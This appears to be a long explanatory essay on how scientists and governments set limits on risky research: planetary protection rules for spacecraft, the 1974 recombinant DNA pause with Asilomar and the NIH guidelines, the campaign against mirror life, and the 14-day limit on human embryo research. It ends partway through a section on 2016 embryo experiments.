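In the 1960s COSPAR aimed to keep the total chance of contaminating a planet below 1 in 1,000 during the period of exploration. Mission planners estimated each spacecraft's share with a formula named after the scientists Sidney Coleman and Carl Sagan:

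$$P_C = N_0 \times R \times P_S \times P_I \times P_R \times P_G$$

*A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026) defines the factors. The values below are invented for illustration and describe a lander bound for Mars.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $N_0$ | Number of organisms on the spacecraft at first | 300,000 |
| $R$ | Fraction that survives sterilisation | 1 in 10,000 |
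| $P_S$ | Chance that a surviving organism reaches the surface | 1 in 2 |
| $P_I$ | Chance that the spacecraft hits the planet | 1 (it intends to land) |
| $P_R$ | Chance that the organism escapes into the environment | 1 in 10 |
| $P_G$ | Chance that an escaped organism grows | 1 in 10,000 |

Sterilisation leaves 30 organisms, of which 15 reach the surface and an average of 1.5 escape. Multiplying 1.5 by the chance of growth gives an expected 0.00015 organisms that grow. Because this number is so small, it is almost the same as the chance that at least one grows, about 1 in 6,700. Six such landers would stay within the limit of 1 in 1,000, and a seventh would exceed it. Without sterilisation, a single lander would be expected to start 1.5 colonies.

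Engineers can measure how many spores survive an oven, but nobody has measured how likely an Earth microbe is to grow on Mars, so that figure is the weak point in the calculation. If it were actually 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the first lander alone would break the limit.

To comply with the treaty, NASA sterilized its two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976 to look for life. Technicians cleaned each lander until its surfaces carried no more than about 300,000 bacterial spores. They then sealed it in a protective shell and baked it at about 112°C for more than a day, which cut the estimated number of surviving spores roughly ten-thousandfold, to about 30. The shell stayed closed through the launch to prevent recontamination. Engineers had to choose electronics, batteries and other parts that could withstand the heat.

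In 1984 COSPAR largely replaced calculations with categories, which depend on where a mission is going and what it will do there.

| Category | Missions | Main requirements in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | To bodies of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | No limit on organisms |
| II | To the Moon, Venus, comets and the giant planets | Documentation; for Moon landers, a list of certain organic materials |
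| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Clean assembly; a low chance of accidental impact or contamination |
| IV | Landers on Mars and, by default, icy worlds | For Mars, at most 500,000 spores in total and 300,000 on surfaces; for icy worlds, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination |
| V | Any mission that brings samples back | For Mars and other suspect bodies, sealed containment on return |

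A Mars lander that searches for living organisms may carry at most 30 spores, either on the whole lander or on the parts that handle samples. The same limit applies to landers sent to "special regions", the places on Mars where Earth organisms would be most likely to multiply.

The spore limit is close to a bright-line rule, because two inspectors can get the same result even if they disagree about Mars. A technician heats a sample to 80°C for 15 minutes, keeps it in a dish of nutrients at 32°C for three days and counts what grows. The count is only a proxy for everything alive on the spacecraft, since many microbes never grow in such a dish.

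### Whether the contamination rules bind

The rules are voluntary, but they have led space agencies to do things they would otherwise have avoided. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) notes that most state agencies follow COSPAR's policy to comply with Article IX. NASA steered its Galileo probe into Jupiter in 2003 and its Cassini probe into Saturn in 2017 so that neither could later crash into a moon that might harbour life. Europe's JUICE spacecraft, now on its way to Jupiter, will fly past the moon Europa twice. Its planners had to keep the chance of contaminating Europa's ocean below 1 in 10,000, and they did so by making a collision that unlikely.

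Compliance has been affordable. Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports a European Space Agency estimate that planetary protection accounts for up to about 5 per cent of the cost of its Rosalind Franklin Mars rover mission and less than 1 per cent for an earlier orbiter. The rules also restrict research, because the places most likely to have life are the hardest to get permission to visit. Some astrobiologists add that meteorites have probably already carried microbes from Earth to Mars.

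Private missions are harder to control. In April 2019 Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon with thousands of dehydrated tardigrades aboard. Tardigrades are microscopic animals that can survive for years without water. An American group, the Arch Mission Foundation, had put them in an archive on the lander, and the foundation's founder later admitted that it had not told SpaceIL. The governments responsible for authorising the flight apparently did not know either.

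Carrying the tardigrades probably broke no biological limit, because COSPAR set none for the Moon, where they could not grow or reproduce. The failure was in the supervision that Article VI requires. COSPAR revised its lunar rules in 2021, and anyone sending a lander to the Moon's poles must now list the organic materials it carries in amounts over one kilogram. A few thousand tardigrades weigh far less than that, so even this list would not have revealed them. COSPAR also has no power over a company, which answers only to the governments that authorise its flight.

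Article IX sets out a formal consultation procedure for disputes, but no government is known to have used it, over contamination or anything else. Engineers, agency officials and scientific committees have put the contamination rules into practice.

### The rules in 2026

COSPAR's latest policy tightens the rules for the outer solar system. It treats every icy world as needing protection unless a mission's team can justify a lower category. To do so, the team must show a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach a region warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. No known Earth organism can reproduce below that temperature. The policy therefore puts the burden of proof on the explorer, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle recommends. The new rules exempt missions already under way or at an advanced stage, so those missions' teams, who were best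 placed to object, did not have to meet them.

The rules for Mars are under pressure to become more flexible, mainly because governments and companies want to send people there. A crew carries trillions of microbes and cannot be sterilised with heat, as equipment can. COSPAR accepts that astronauts on the surface will not be able to do everything inside sealed systems, but its policy is that planetary protection goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission to Mars". The policy sets no numerical limit for such a mission.

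By January 2026, NASA had cancelled its directive on contamination from crewed Mars missions, and its requirements for robotic missions were due to expire in September (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026, *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status*). In late September the agency's head, Jared Isaacman, ordered a move from "procedure-heavy, prescriptive bioburden rules" to mathematical models of contamination (Cowing, 2026, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*). NASA would return at once to a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission, which Isaacman said had originally reflected only how well engineers could sterilise with dry heat. Missions that search for life would keep their existing requirements. Isaacman asked for recommendations by December covering every body that NASA explores.

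Cowing (2026) reports in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* that on 29 September COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a second way for Mars missions to comply. A mission could either meet the spore limits or use a model to show that its chance of contaminating Mars within 50 years is no more than 1 in 10,000. The proposal then went to COSPAR's Bureau for final approval.

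There is a scientific case for the change. A spore count does not show whether the spores could escape from the spacecraft or grow on Mars. In November, *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026) reported a study which found that spores spreading from a lander were unlikely to contaminate samples that later missions test for life.

But a model is harder to check than a spore count, because an inspector has to judge its assumptions, including the unmeasured chance of growth. NASA has brought in outside microbiologists, planetary scientists and a lawyer to review the evidence for Mars, according to Cowing (2026), in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*. These reviewers report to the head of NASA, which also wants to fly the missions.

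## The pause on recombinant DNA and the rules that followed

In July 1974 a group of leading American molecular biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments that a few laboratories had just learned to do. Nobody had fallen ill, and the danger was hypothetical. No scientists had voluntarily paused a new field of research before, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The pause lasted seven months. The safety rules that followed were still in force 50 years later, though Congress never made them law.

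### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that each cut at a particular sequence. Some of these enzymes leave short loose ends, which stick to any piece of DNA that the same enzyme has cut. Researchers can use these ends to splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and then put the plasmid into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene. Some bacteria also make the protein that the gene encodes, which is how companies now manufacture insulin.

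Janet Mertz joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford as a graduate student in December 1970. She planned to study how SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, worked by putting its genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), she mentioned the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1971, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could escape and spread a cancer-causing gene through the human population. He contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter after consulting colleagues.

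Mertz had her own doubts. As an undergraduate she had taken a course in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed how governments might use gene manipulation for eugenics or war, and she told Berg she would not continue her original project. In April 1972 an experiment of hers led her and a colleague, Ronald Davis, to a much easier way to join DNA, and by early June she had used it to make the molecules that had worried Pollack. She could probably have been the first person to clone a gene. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put the molecules into bacteria, she said she had destroyed them in an autoclave.

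An informal understanding among a few scientists had therefore stopped an experiment that one of them could do. Berg's group also missed a discovery as a result. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who worked with plasmids and did not need a tumour virus, cloned bacterial DNA in March 1973. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had watched Mertz give up her experiment and chose frog DNA because it was less likely to raise objections. By October, he, Boyer and Cohen had got bacteria to copy frog genes. Berg learned of the work only after they had finished, and was upset.

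### The Berg letter

In January 1973 Berg and others held a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg told the participants that to make no serious effort to define the risks was "to play Russian roulette" with other people's health as well as their own. Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives it would save. Berg later had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to the virus SV40. All of them had antibodies, which showed that they had been exposed, though no one was ill.

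That June, at a conference in New Hampshire, Boyer described how he and Cohen had joined two plasmids that each made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. His account alarmed some of the younger scientists there. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for a committee on the risks, and the Academy asked Berg to lead it.

*Science* published the committee's letter on 26 July 1974. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), the letter asked scientists to defer any experiment that might give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. It also asked them to defer joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They could still join other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but should "carefully weigh" such work first,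 since animal cells might contain sequences related to tumour viruses. The letter asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international conference.

The letter therefore left scientists free to do the most valuable work. The genes for insulin and other hormones are ordinary animal DNA, which scientists could go on cloning if they took care. A few weeks earlier, the *New York Times* had reported on Morrow's frog experiment and the prospect of using bacteria to make insulin.

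Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, said in 1975 that one colleague had accused the Americans of setting up a "closed shop", in which they would go on exploring their early results while asking everyone else to stop. The European Molecular Biology Organization responded by helping to sponsor the conference, and one of its members, Sydney Brenner, helped to organise it.

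### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

About 150 scientists, almost a third of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with a scheme that matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, released in June 1976.

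The guidelines relied on two kinds of barrier. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory, with four levels ranging from P1, an ordinary laboratory with no special engineering, to P4, an isolated one with airlocks, protective clothing and low air pressure so that air flowed in, not out. Biological containment meant using weakened strains of *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive if they escaped. For some experiments, a researcher could choose between a stricter laboratory and a weaker strain. The guidelines also banned some work, including experiments with the DNA of certain pathogens and the deliberate release of recombinant organisms, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977).

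An inspector could easily check whether a laboratory had an airlock or an approved strain, but it was much less certain whether an experiment needed them. The scientists who drew up the categories put DNA from animals and other higher organisms among the most dangerous because they suspected that it contained dormant tumour viruses. A team therefore needed a P4 laboratory to clone the natural human insulin gene. Stanley Falkow, who studied bacteria, complained that virologists had dominated the discussion and that the strictest bans fell on people who worked with microorganisms.

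The guidelines were soft law, without the force of regulations, and at first they bound only researchers whom NIH funded. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines for the work they funded, and that most companies chose to comply. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a statute because scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them faster.

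The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had a conflict of interest, since it would regulate the same research that it funded. But the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's recombinant DNA committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the arrangement worked partly because the federal government paid for most of the research. Scientists knew they could lose their grants for a violation. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

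### Why Congress passed nothing

In 1977 a federal law on recombinant DNA looked almost certain. The Environmental Law Reporter predicted that legislation would "likely take final shape very soon". The National Library of Medicine counts at least twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979.

The administration's bill, S. 1217, would have required anyone doing recombinant DNA work, including companies, to use a licensed facility, and would have let the government inspect facilities and punish violations. Another pair of bills would have made researchers pay for any injury they caused, even if they were not at fault, and refused patents to anyone who broke the NIH rules. One proposal would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risks. S. 1217 and a later House bill, H.R. 11192, got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber.

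Some members of Congress wanted a law with heavy penalties, some trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and others thought each community should decide. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and mildest bill, which would have replaced local restrictions with temporary federal ones. Like Darwin's bill on vivisection, it was a moderate measure that scientists could accept in place of something worse. But stricter bills soon displaced it, and Cohen was among the scientists who worked to defeat them.

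The guidelines probably hurt the bills' chances as well. They already covered most of the research, so legislators faced no obvious emergency if they did nothing. The main gap was private industry, which in 1977 was small and mostly followed the guidelines. Every month without an accident also made a law seem less urgent.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA research in 1977. The city council had held heated hearings, and a board of residents had studied the science and voted to let the research go ahead with extra safeguards. The city's biohazards committee visited laboratories and reviewed the containment for every proposed experiment, whereas the NIH rules applied only to federally funded research. A few other cities and states also passed laws, and some scientists wanted Congress to set a single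 national rule, partly because many more local and state laws might follow.

### The patent and the race for insulin

Cohen reported the gene-cloning method to Stanford's patent office on 24 June 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared. Both he and Boyer signed the letter. Stanford filed for a patent in November, during the pause and three months before Asilomar.

The patent application did not break the pause, which covered experiments, not patents. But it gave the university and the two inventors a financial interest in a technique whose risks scientists were about to assess. Berg knew of the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. Most participants at Asilomar did not know about it. Robert Helling, who co-wrote the first cloning paper, asked Cohen about it there and recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it.

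Stanford argued that a patent would promote safety because the university could require licensees to follow the NIH rules. Its licensing manager, Niels Reimers, admitted that the main safeguard was the scientists' own restraint. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, to sell products made with the technique.

The first known breach of the guidelines came during the race to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, began using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. The team learned of the problem on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria into March, and later destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. The team then published a successful experiment with a certified plasmid, completed only three weeks after that plasmid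 was certified, and some people suspected that the researchers had not done the work as described. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The rules still changed what the competitors did. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial insulin gene from scratch. The guidelines did not cover this approach because they were meant for unknown stretches of natural DNA that might hide a virus, and an artificial gene contained only what the chemists put in it. Genentech had avoided the restriction by removing the hazard that justified it, and its bacteria made human insulin in September 1978.

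### How the rules loosened

The 1976 guidelines did not explain how anyone could change them. Walters thinks this was a bigger problem than their strictness, because every proposal to relax them looked like an attempt to break them. NIH added a procedure in 1978. It had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, the committee debated it in public, and the director decided. Johnson traces what followed:

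| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH reissued the guidelines in a less restrictive form and added the procedure for revising them |
| January 1980 | It lowered containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies |
| November 1980 | It lowered containment again and reduced what researchers had to report |
| July 1981 | It exempted most work with K-12 altogether |
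| April 1982 | It kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money, but required prior review only for certain experiments |

The burden of proof had shifted. Under the Berg letter, scientists were to leave the listed experiments alone until someone had evaluated the danger, but by 1982 they could do most experiments unless the committee had a particular reason for concern. David Baltimore, who had signed the letter and opened the 1975 conference, proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish all penalties. The committee preferred, by 17 votes to 3, a proposal that kept the guidelines compulsory.

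The rules were relaxed largely because of the evidence. Experiments with *E. coli* had caused no known harm. Biologists had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, so a bacterium that picked up a natural animal gene usually could not use it. But Fredrickson complained that the early restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", since researchers had to do the experiments to find out whether they were safe. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that the relaxed rules soon made obsolete.

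Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most. He was a member of the committee and sympathetic to it, so his estimate may be too low. But Genentech made insulin within four years of the pause, which suggests that he is roughly right.

The good safety record continued after NIH had dropped most of the precautions, so it doesn't show that they worked. The experiments were probably safe all along, but the scientists of 1974 could not have known that. They accepted moderately burdensome precautions, which were relaxed when the risk turned out to be small. This was possible because NIH had a procedure for relaxing them and because cautious experiments could provide evidence about the risk.

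### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the technique. He thought the first involved values and politics that would confuse a discussion of laboratory hazards. The organisers had considered inviting Signer, whose course had influenced Mertz. Signer proposed to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and they did not invite him.

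Critics see this as the conference's main failure. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, points out that scientists and the public had been arguing since the 1960s about cloning and redesigning people, and that Asilomar reduced this moral debate to a technical one, which scientists held largely behind closed doors. Mertz herself thought society should decide whether a discovery was to its benefit. Protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977 chanted "we will not be cloned", and governments later had to address the excluded subjects of human cloning and embryo editing separately.

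Defenders answer that scientists warned the public about a danger nobody had demonstrated, and made some sacrifice to do so. Walters accepts that the guest list was narrow but thinks this matters less than the result. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) calls the process a "remarkable success story" because it let scientists reconsider the risks as they learned more. The process also became more open. NIH's committee met in public, and in December 1978 it gained fourteen members, six of whom were not biologists. Fredrickson at first feared that lay members would not understand the science, but later decided that they had calmed the controversy.

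The narrow agenda probably helped 150 scientists agree in less than four days. They could compare the danger of two experiments without first settling whether anyone should redesign human beings. But the critics are right that this had a drawback, because the guidelines contained nothing about who should profit from the technique. By the time the public took an interest in that question, Stanford had applied for its patent and Boyer had founded a company.

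### The 2026 draft

NIH has updated the guidelines many times, and they still apply to institutions that receive its money. On 19 August 2026 it proposed to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains the full draft. The 1976 rules singled out a technique, but the new ones would cover laboratory research on anything that might harm human health, including toxins, prions and natural germs that cause human disease, as well as genetically modified organisms.

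The draft would relax some controls and tighten others. Local biosafety committees could let one or a few members approve certain low-risk experiments, a practice the current rules forbid. The policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants unless they threatened human health. Institutions would have to publish all their incident reports online. Committees would have to ask NIH before approving work on a new kind of disease-causing agent with no established safety level.

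The draft is still soft law. NIH would enforce it through grant conditions, which would also cover privately funded research at any institution that takes NIH money. A company that takes no NIH money could ignore it. The comment period ended on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

### The campaign against mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the reversed forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed molecules. No one has made one, and the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) puts the ability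 to make one at least a decade away.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems evolved to recognise natural bacteria and might miss mirror ones. The viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might miss them too, and most antibiotics would not work on them. Mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and crops and spread through the environment with little to stop them. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

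This is a moratorium with an exit condition, and like the Berg letter it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. But scientists in the 1970s could start with low-risk experiments in secure laboratories and relax the rules step by step as they learned. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that this approach offers little protection against mirror life, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Researchers can still collect some evidence without making a mirror organism, for example by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

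The campaign has succeeded most clearly among scientists. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that virtually everyone who had been interested in building mirror cells had agreed not to, according to a news story reposted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that no group is known to be working on mirror cells, though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects as recently as 2019. These researchers stopped pursuing mirror cells before they were able to make them.

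Institutions have moved more slowly. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that participants in a 2025 conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement against creating mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. ECOticias reports that two American philanthropies, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, will not fund work aimed at mirror organisms.

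The strongest measure so far against the creation of mirror organisms is a policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes creating these organisms, according to a note to the policy's main table. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Stopping privately funded work would require another law, according to the policy.

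That gap is larger than it was in the 1970s. Walters cites NIH figures showing that American industry spent $18.6 billion on health research in 1995, while the federal government spent $13.4 billion. No known national law or treaty specifically forbids mirror life. Kalra and colleagues recommend starting work now on both national laws and treaties, and on cooperation with China, since a ban in one country would not protect that country from an organism made in another.

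Some scientists doubt that mirror life is dangerous. The biochemist David Perrin says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that others thought it too early to call for a moratorium, because nobody had shown that mirror life was feasible or harmful. But a mirror bacterium would have few uses. The main one would be making mirror molecules, which chemists may be able to produce in sufficient quantity without it. A ban on creating one would therefore deprive researchers and companies of little.

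Banning the steps towards a mirror bacterium would sacrifice more potential benefits than banning the bacterium itself. Some scientists want to stop at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds proteins in every cell. It would bring a mirror bacterium closer, but it could also make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. Another proposal is to limit the mirror DNA that companies may sell, so that a customer could buy a few genes but nothing close to a whole genome. An inspector could check that limit by measuring the DNA's length. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works with mirror proteins, thinks the line should fall well short of a living cell, so that a small violation would not lead to disaster. Scientists have not agreed where to draw the line, and some laboratories are already working on synthetic ribosomes for other reasons.

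## The 14-day limit on human embryo research

The organisers of Asilomar left the engineering of human beings off their agenda, but governments soon had to decide what scientists could do with human embryos. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish and transfer the embryo to the womb. The process often leaves embryos that no patient will use, so scientists now had living human embryos to study, and no country had a law about them.

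### An American proposal and a British committee

The Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare was the first to propose a 14-day limit, in 1979. It would have allowed research until about the time an embryo finishes implanting in the womb. Before reporting, the board held eleven hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than 2,000 documents from the public, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021). The government never adopted the proposal, and American researchers still cannot use federal money for research on human embryos.

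The British government set up a committee of inquiry in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Anti-abortion groups were growing, and some hoped to use any new law on embryos to overturn the Abortion Act of 1967. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin 2019) reconstructs how the committee worked from newly released government files. On 9 November 1983 the committee spent a whole day on whether to allow experiments on embryos at all. Its senior scientist, the biologist Anne McLaren, wrote a discussion paper for the meeting, but it has never been found. All the members supported IVF, but seven of the 16 eventually dissented over research. Three opposed any research on embryos, and four opposed creating embryos specifically for it.

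In the *Warnock Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the majority of the Warnock Committee proposed that nobody should keep an embryo alive outside a woman's body for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time in a freezer. They also proposed that a new authority with a lay chair should license all research and send inspectors to laboratories. The committee called setting up this authority "by far the most urgent" of its recommendations.

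The committee knew it was making rules for things nobody could yet do. In its report, it discussed growing a child entirely outside the womb and considered this too far in the future to predict. It reassured anxious readers that the 14-day limit would make any such attempt a crime.

### Why day 14

In its first two weeks a human embryo has no head, back or front. By about day five it is a hollow ball of cells, most of which will form the placenta and the membranes around the foetus. On about day 14 or 15, cells heap up at one end of a flat disc inside the ball and begin to move inward, forming the primitive streak. The cells then form three layers. One becomes the gut and lungs, one the muscles and connective tissue, and one the skin and nervous system.

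Identical twins can form only until about day 14, while the disc can still split or grow two primitive streaks. The committee gave this as its reason for choosing the streak as the limit. An embryo that might still become two people is hard to describe as one particular person. Developing the argument, the philosopher Ingmar Persson later said that a child who grows into an adult is the same individual throughout, but a five-day embryo does not simply grow into a person, because it also turns into a placenta and a sac.

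Critics find the twinning argument weak, because an embryo that can divide may still be one living thing before it does. PET's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* calls the argument an odd basis for such an important rule, since an embryo used in research will never become an individual anyway.

The limit falls a few days before the nervous system begins to form, although many people believe the two coincide, according to the same article. The tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord first appears on about day 18, which is why the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested a 17-day limit. The committee noted that someone who cared only about suffering might set the limit a few days before the first signs of a central nervous system, which it dated to day 22 or 23. A 14-day limit therefore left a margin of safety, although the committee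 did not base its case on that margin.

People with incompatible views about embryos could therefore support the same 14-day limit, just as physiologists and humanitarians had both accepted experiments on anaesthetised animals in 1876. The lawyer Jonathan Montgomery makes this point in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017). Legislators do not have to agree on why a limit is right, though they would probably reject one that seemed arbitrary.

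Warnock cared more about having a fixed number of days than about which number it was. If the law had referred only to a stage of development, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that it was growing unusually slowly, and experts would have had to investigate every case. "But everyone can count up to 14," Warnock wrote in 2017, "and everyone can keep and examine records." She admitted that the committee could have picked a slightly different number.

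Parliament eventually based the limit on both a stage of development and a number of days. Researchers must stop when the primitive streak appears or at 14 days, whichever comes first.

The limit does not save any embryos. Researchers must destroy an embryo that reaches day 14, because the law also forbids placing it in a womb after research. It is harder to say what the law protects. The committee had said that embryos deserved respect, but Warnock later regretted the word because "you cannot respectfully pour something down the sink". She preferred to say that research on embryos should not be frivolous.

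### Powell's bill and the free vote

The report met strong opposition in Parliament. In a Lords debate in October 1984, recorded in Hansard's *Human Fertilisation*, the Marquess of Reading complained that the committee denied that an embryo was a person without defining a person. Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP and former Conservative minister, then introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. It would have allowed people to create or keep a human embryo only to help a particular woman have a child, which would have ended embryo research.

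In February 1985 the Commons approved the principle of Powell's bill by 238 votes to 66. But it was a private member's bill, with little time for debate, and its opponents used that time up. In June they spent hours arguing over a motion to call a by-election in Wales.

The vote alarmed researchers. That year, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which applied the 14-day limit although no law required it. In November, supporters of research founded a campaign group called Progress. Its successor, the Progress Educational Trust (PET), is still active. The campaigners talked less about satisfying scientific curiosity and more about preventing miscarriages and inherited diseases.

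McLaren and the voluntary licensing body also began to call the embryo a "pre-embryo" until the primitive streak appeared, because most of its cells would never be part of the foetus. Opponents accused scientists of renaming the embryo to make experiments on it more acceptable, and some supporters of research disliked the word too. The biology was sound, but biologists had not used the word until they needed to win a vote. Parliament did not adopt it in the 1990 Act, which refers simply to embryos.

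The government's 1990 bill gave Parliament a choice between two clauses, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it under licence for up to 14 days. The parties let their members vote as they wished. The Lords voted to allow research by 234 to 80 in February, and the Commons did so by 364 to 193 on 23 April.

The number of MPs voting against research had fallen only from 238 to 193 in five years. The number voting for it had risen more than fivefold, so most of the new support must have come from members who had not voted in 1985 or had not yet been elected. MPs could also consider the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid an inherited disease, which a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London had reported a few days before the vote. Warnock's committee had expected such tests to remain impractical "for some considerable time".

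The limit also won votes. Warnock told an interviewer, quoted by BioEdge, that the proposals got through Parliament only because they set a definite number of days. According to Montgomery, this worked partly because ministers had an answer for members who worried about experiments on beings that could feel. They could say that no such experiments were proposed, since the bill allowed research only on very early embryos.

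### Licences in Britain, guidelines elsewhere

The 1990 Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses each research project separately. A project must serve a purpose listed in the Act, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage, and must need to use human embryos. The committee had wanted applicants to state how many embryos they would use, how many days they would keep them and how they would dispose of them. Inspectors can check the answers against the laboratory's records.

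The HFEA can weigh a project's value only up to day 14. Parliament widened the list of permitted purposes in 2001 and revised much of the Act in 2008, but did not change the limit. A Commons committee reviewed the whole subject in 2005. It still thought Warnock's view, that an embryo matters more as it develops, was the most ethically sound and practical one, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005).

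Many other countries have weaker rules or stricter ones. Matthews and colleagues described the position in 2021:

| Approach | Examples |
|---|---|
| The law bans research on human embryos | Austria, Germany, Italy, Russia, Turkey |
| The law allows some research for up to 14 days | Britain, Canada, South Korea, Sweden |
| The state regulates research but sets no particular limit | Israel |
| The state withholds federal money, but no federal law sets a limit for private work | United States |

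No treaty required the limit, but scientists appeared to respect it whether or not it was law where they worked. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines laboratories and journals in many countries follow, told its members not to grow embryos past 14 days. A researcher who ignored the guidelines could have had trouble publishing the results or finding partners abroad.

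### The experiments of 2016

Warnock wrote that before 2016, laboratories had mostly kept embryos alive for three to five days, and never for more than nine. Blackshaw says in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021) that researchers were satisfied with the limit because they could not come close to reaching it.

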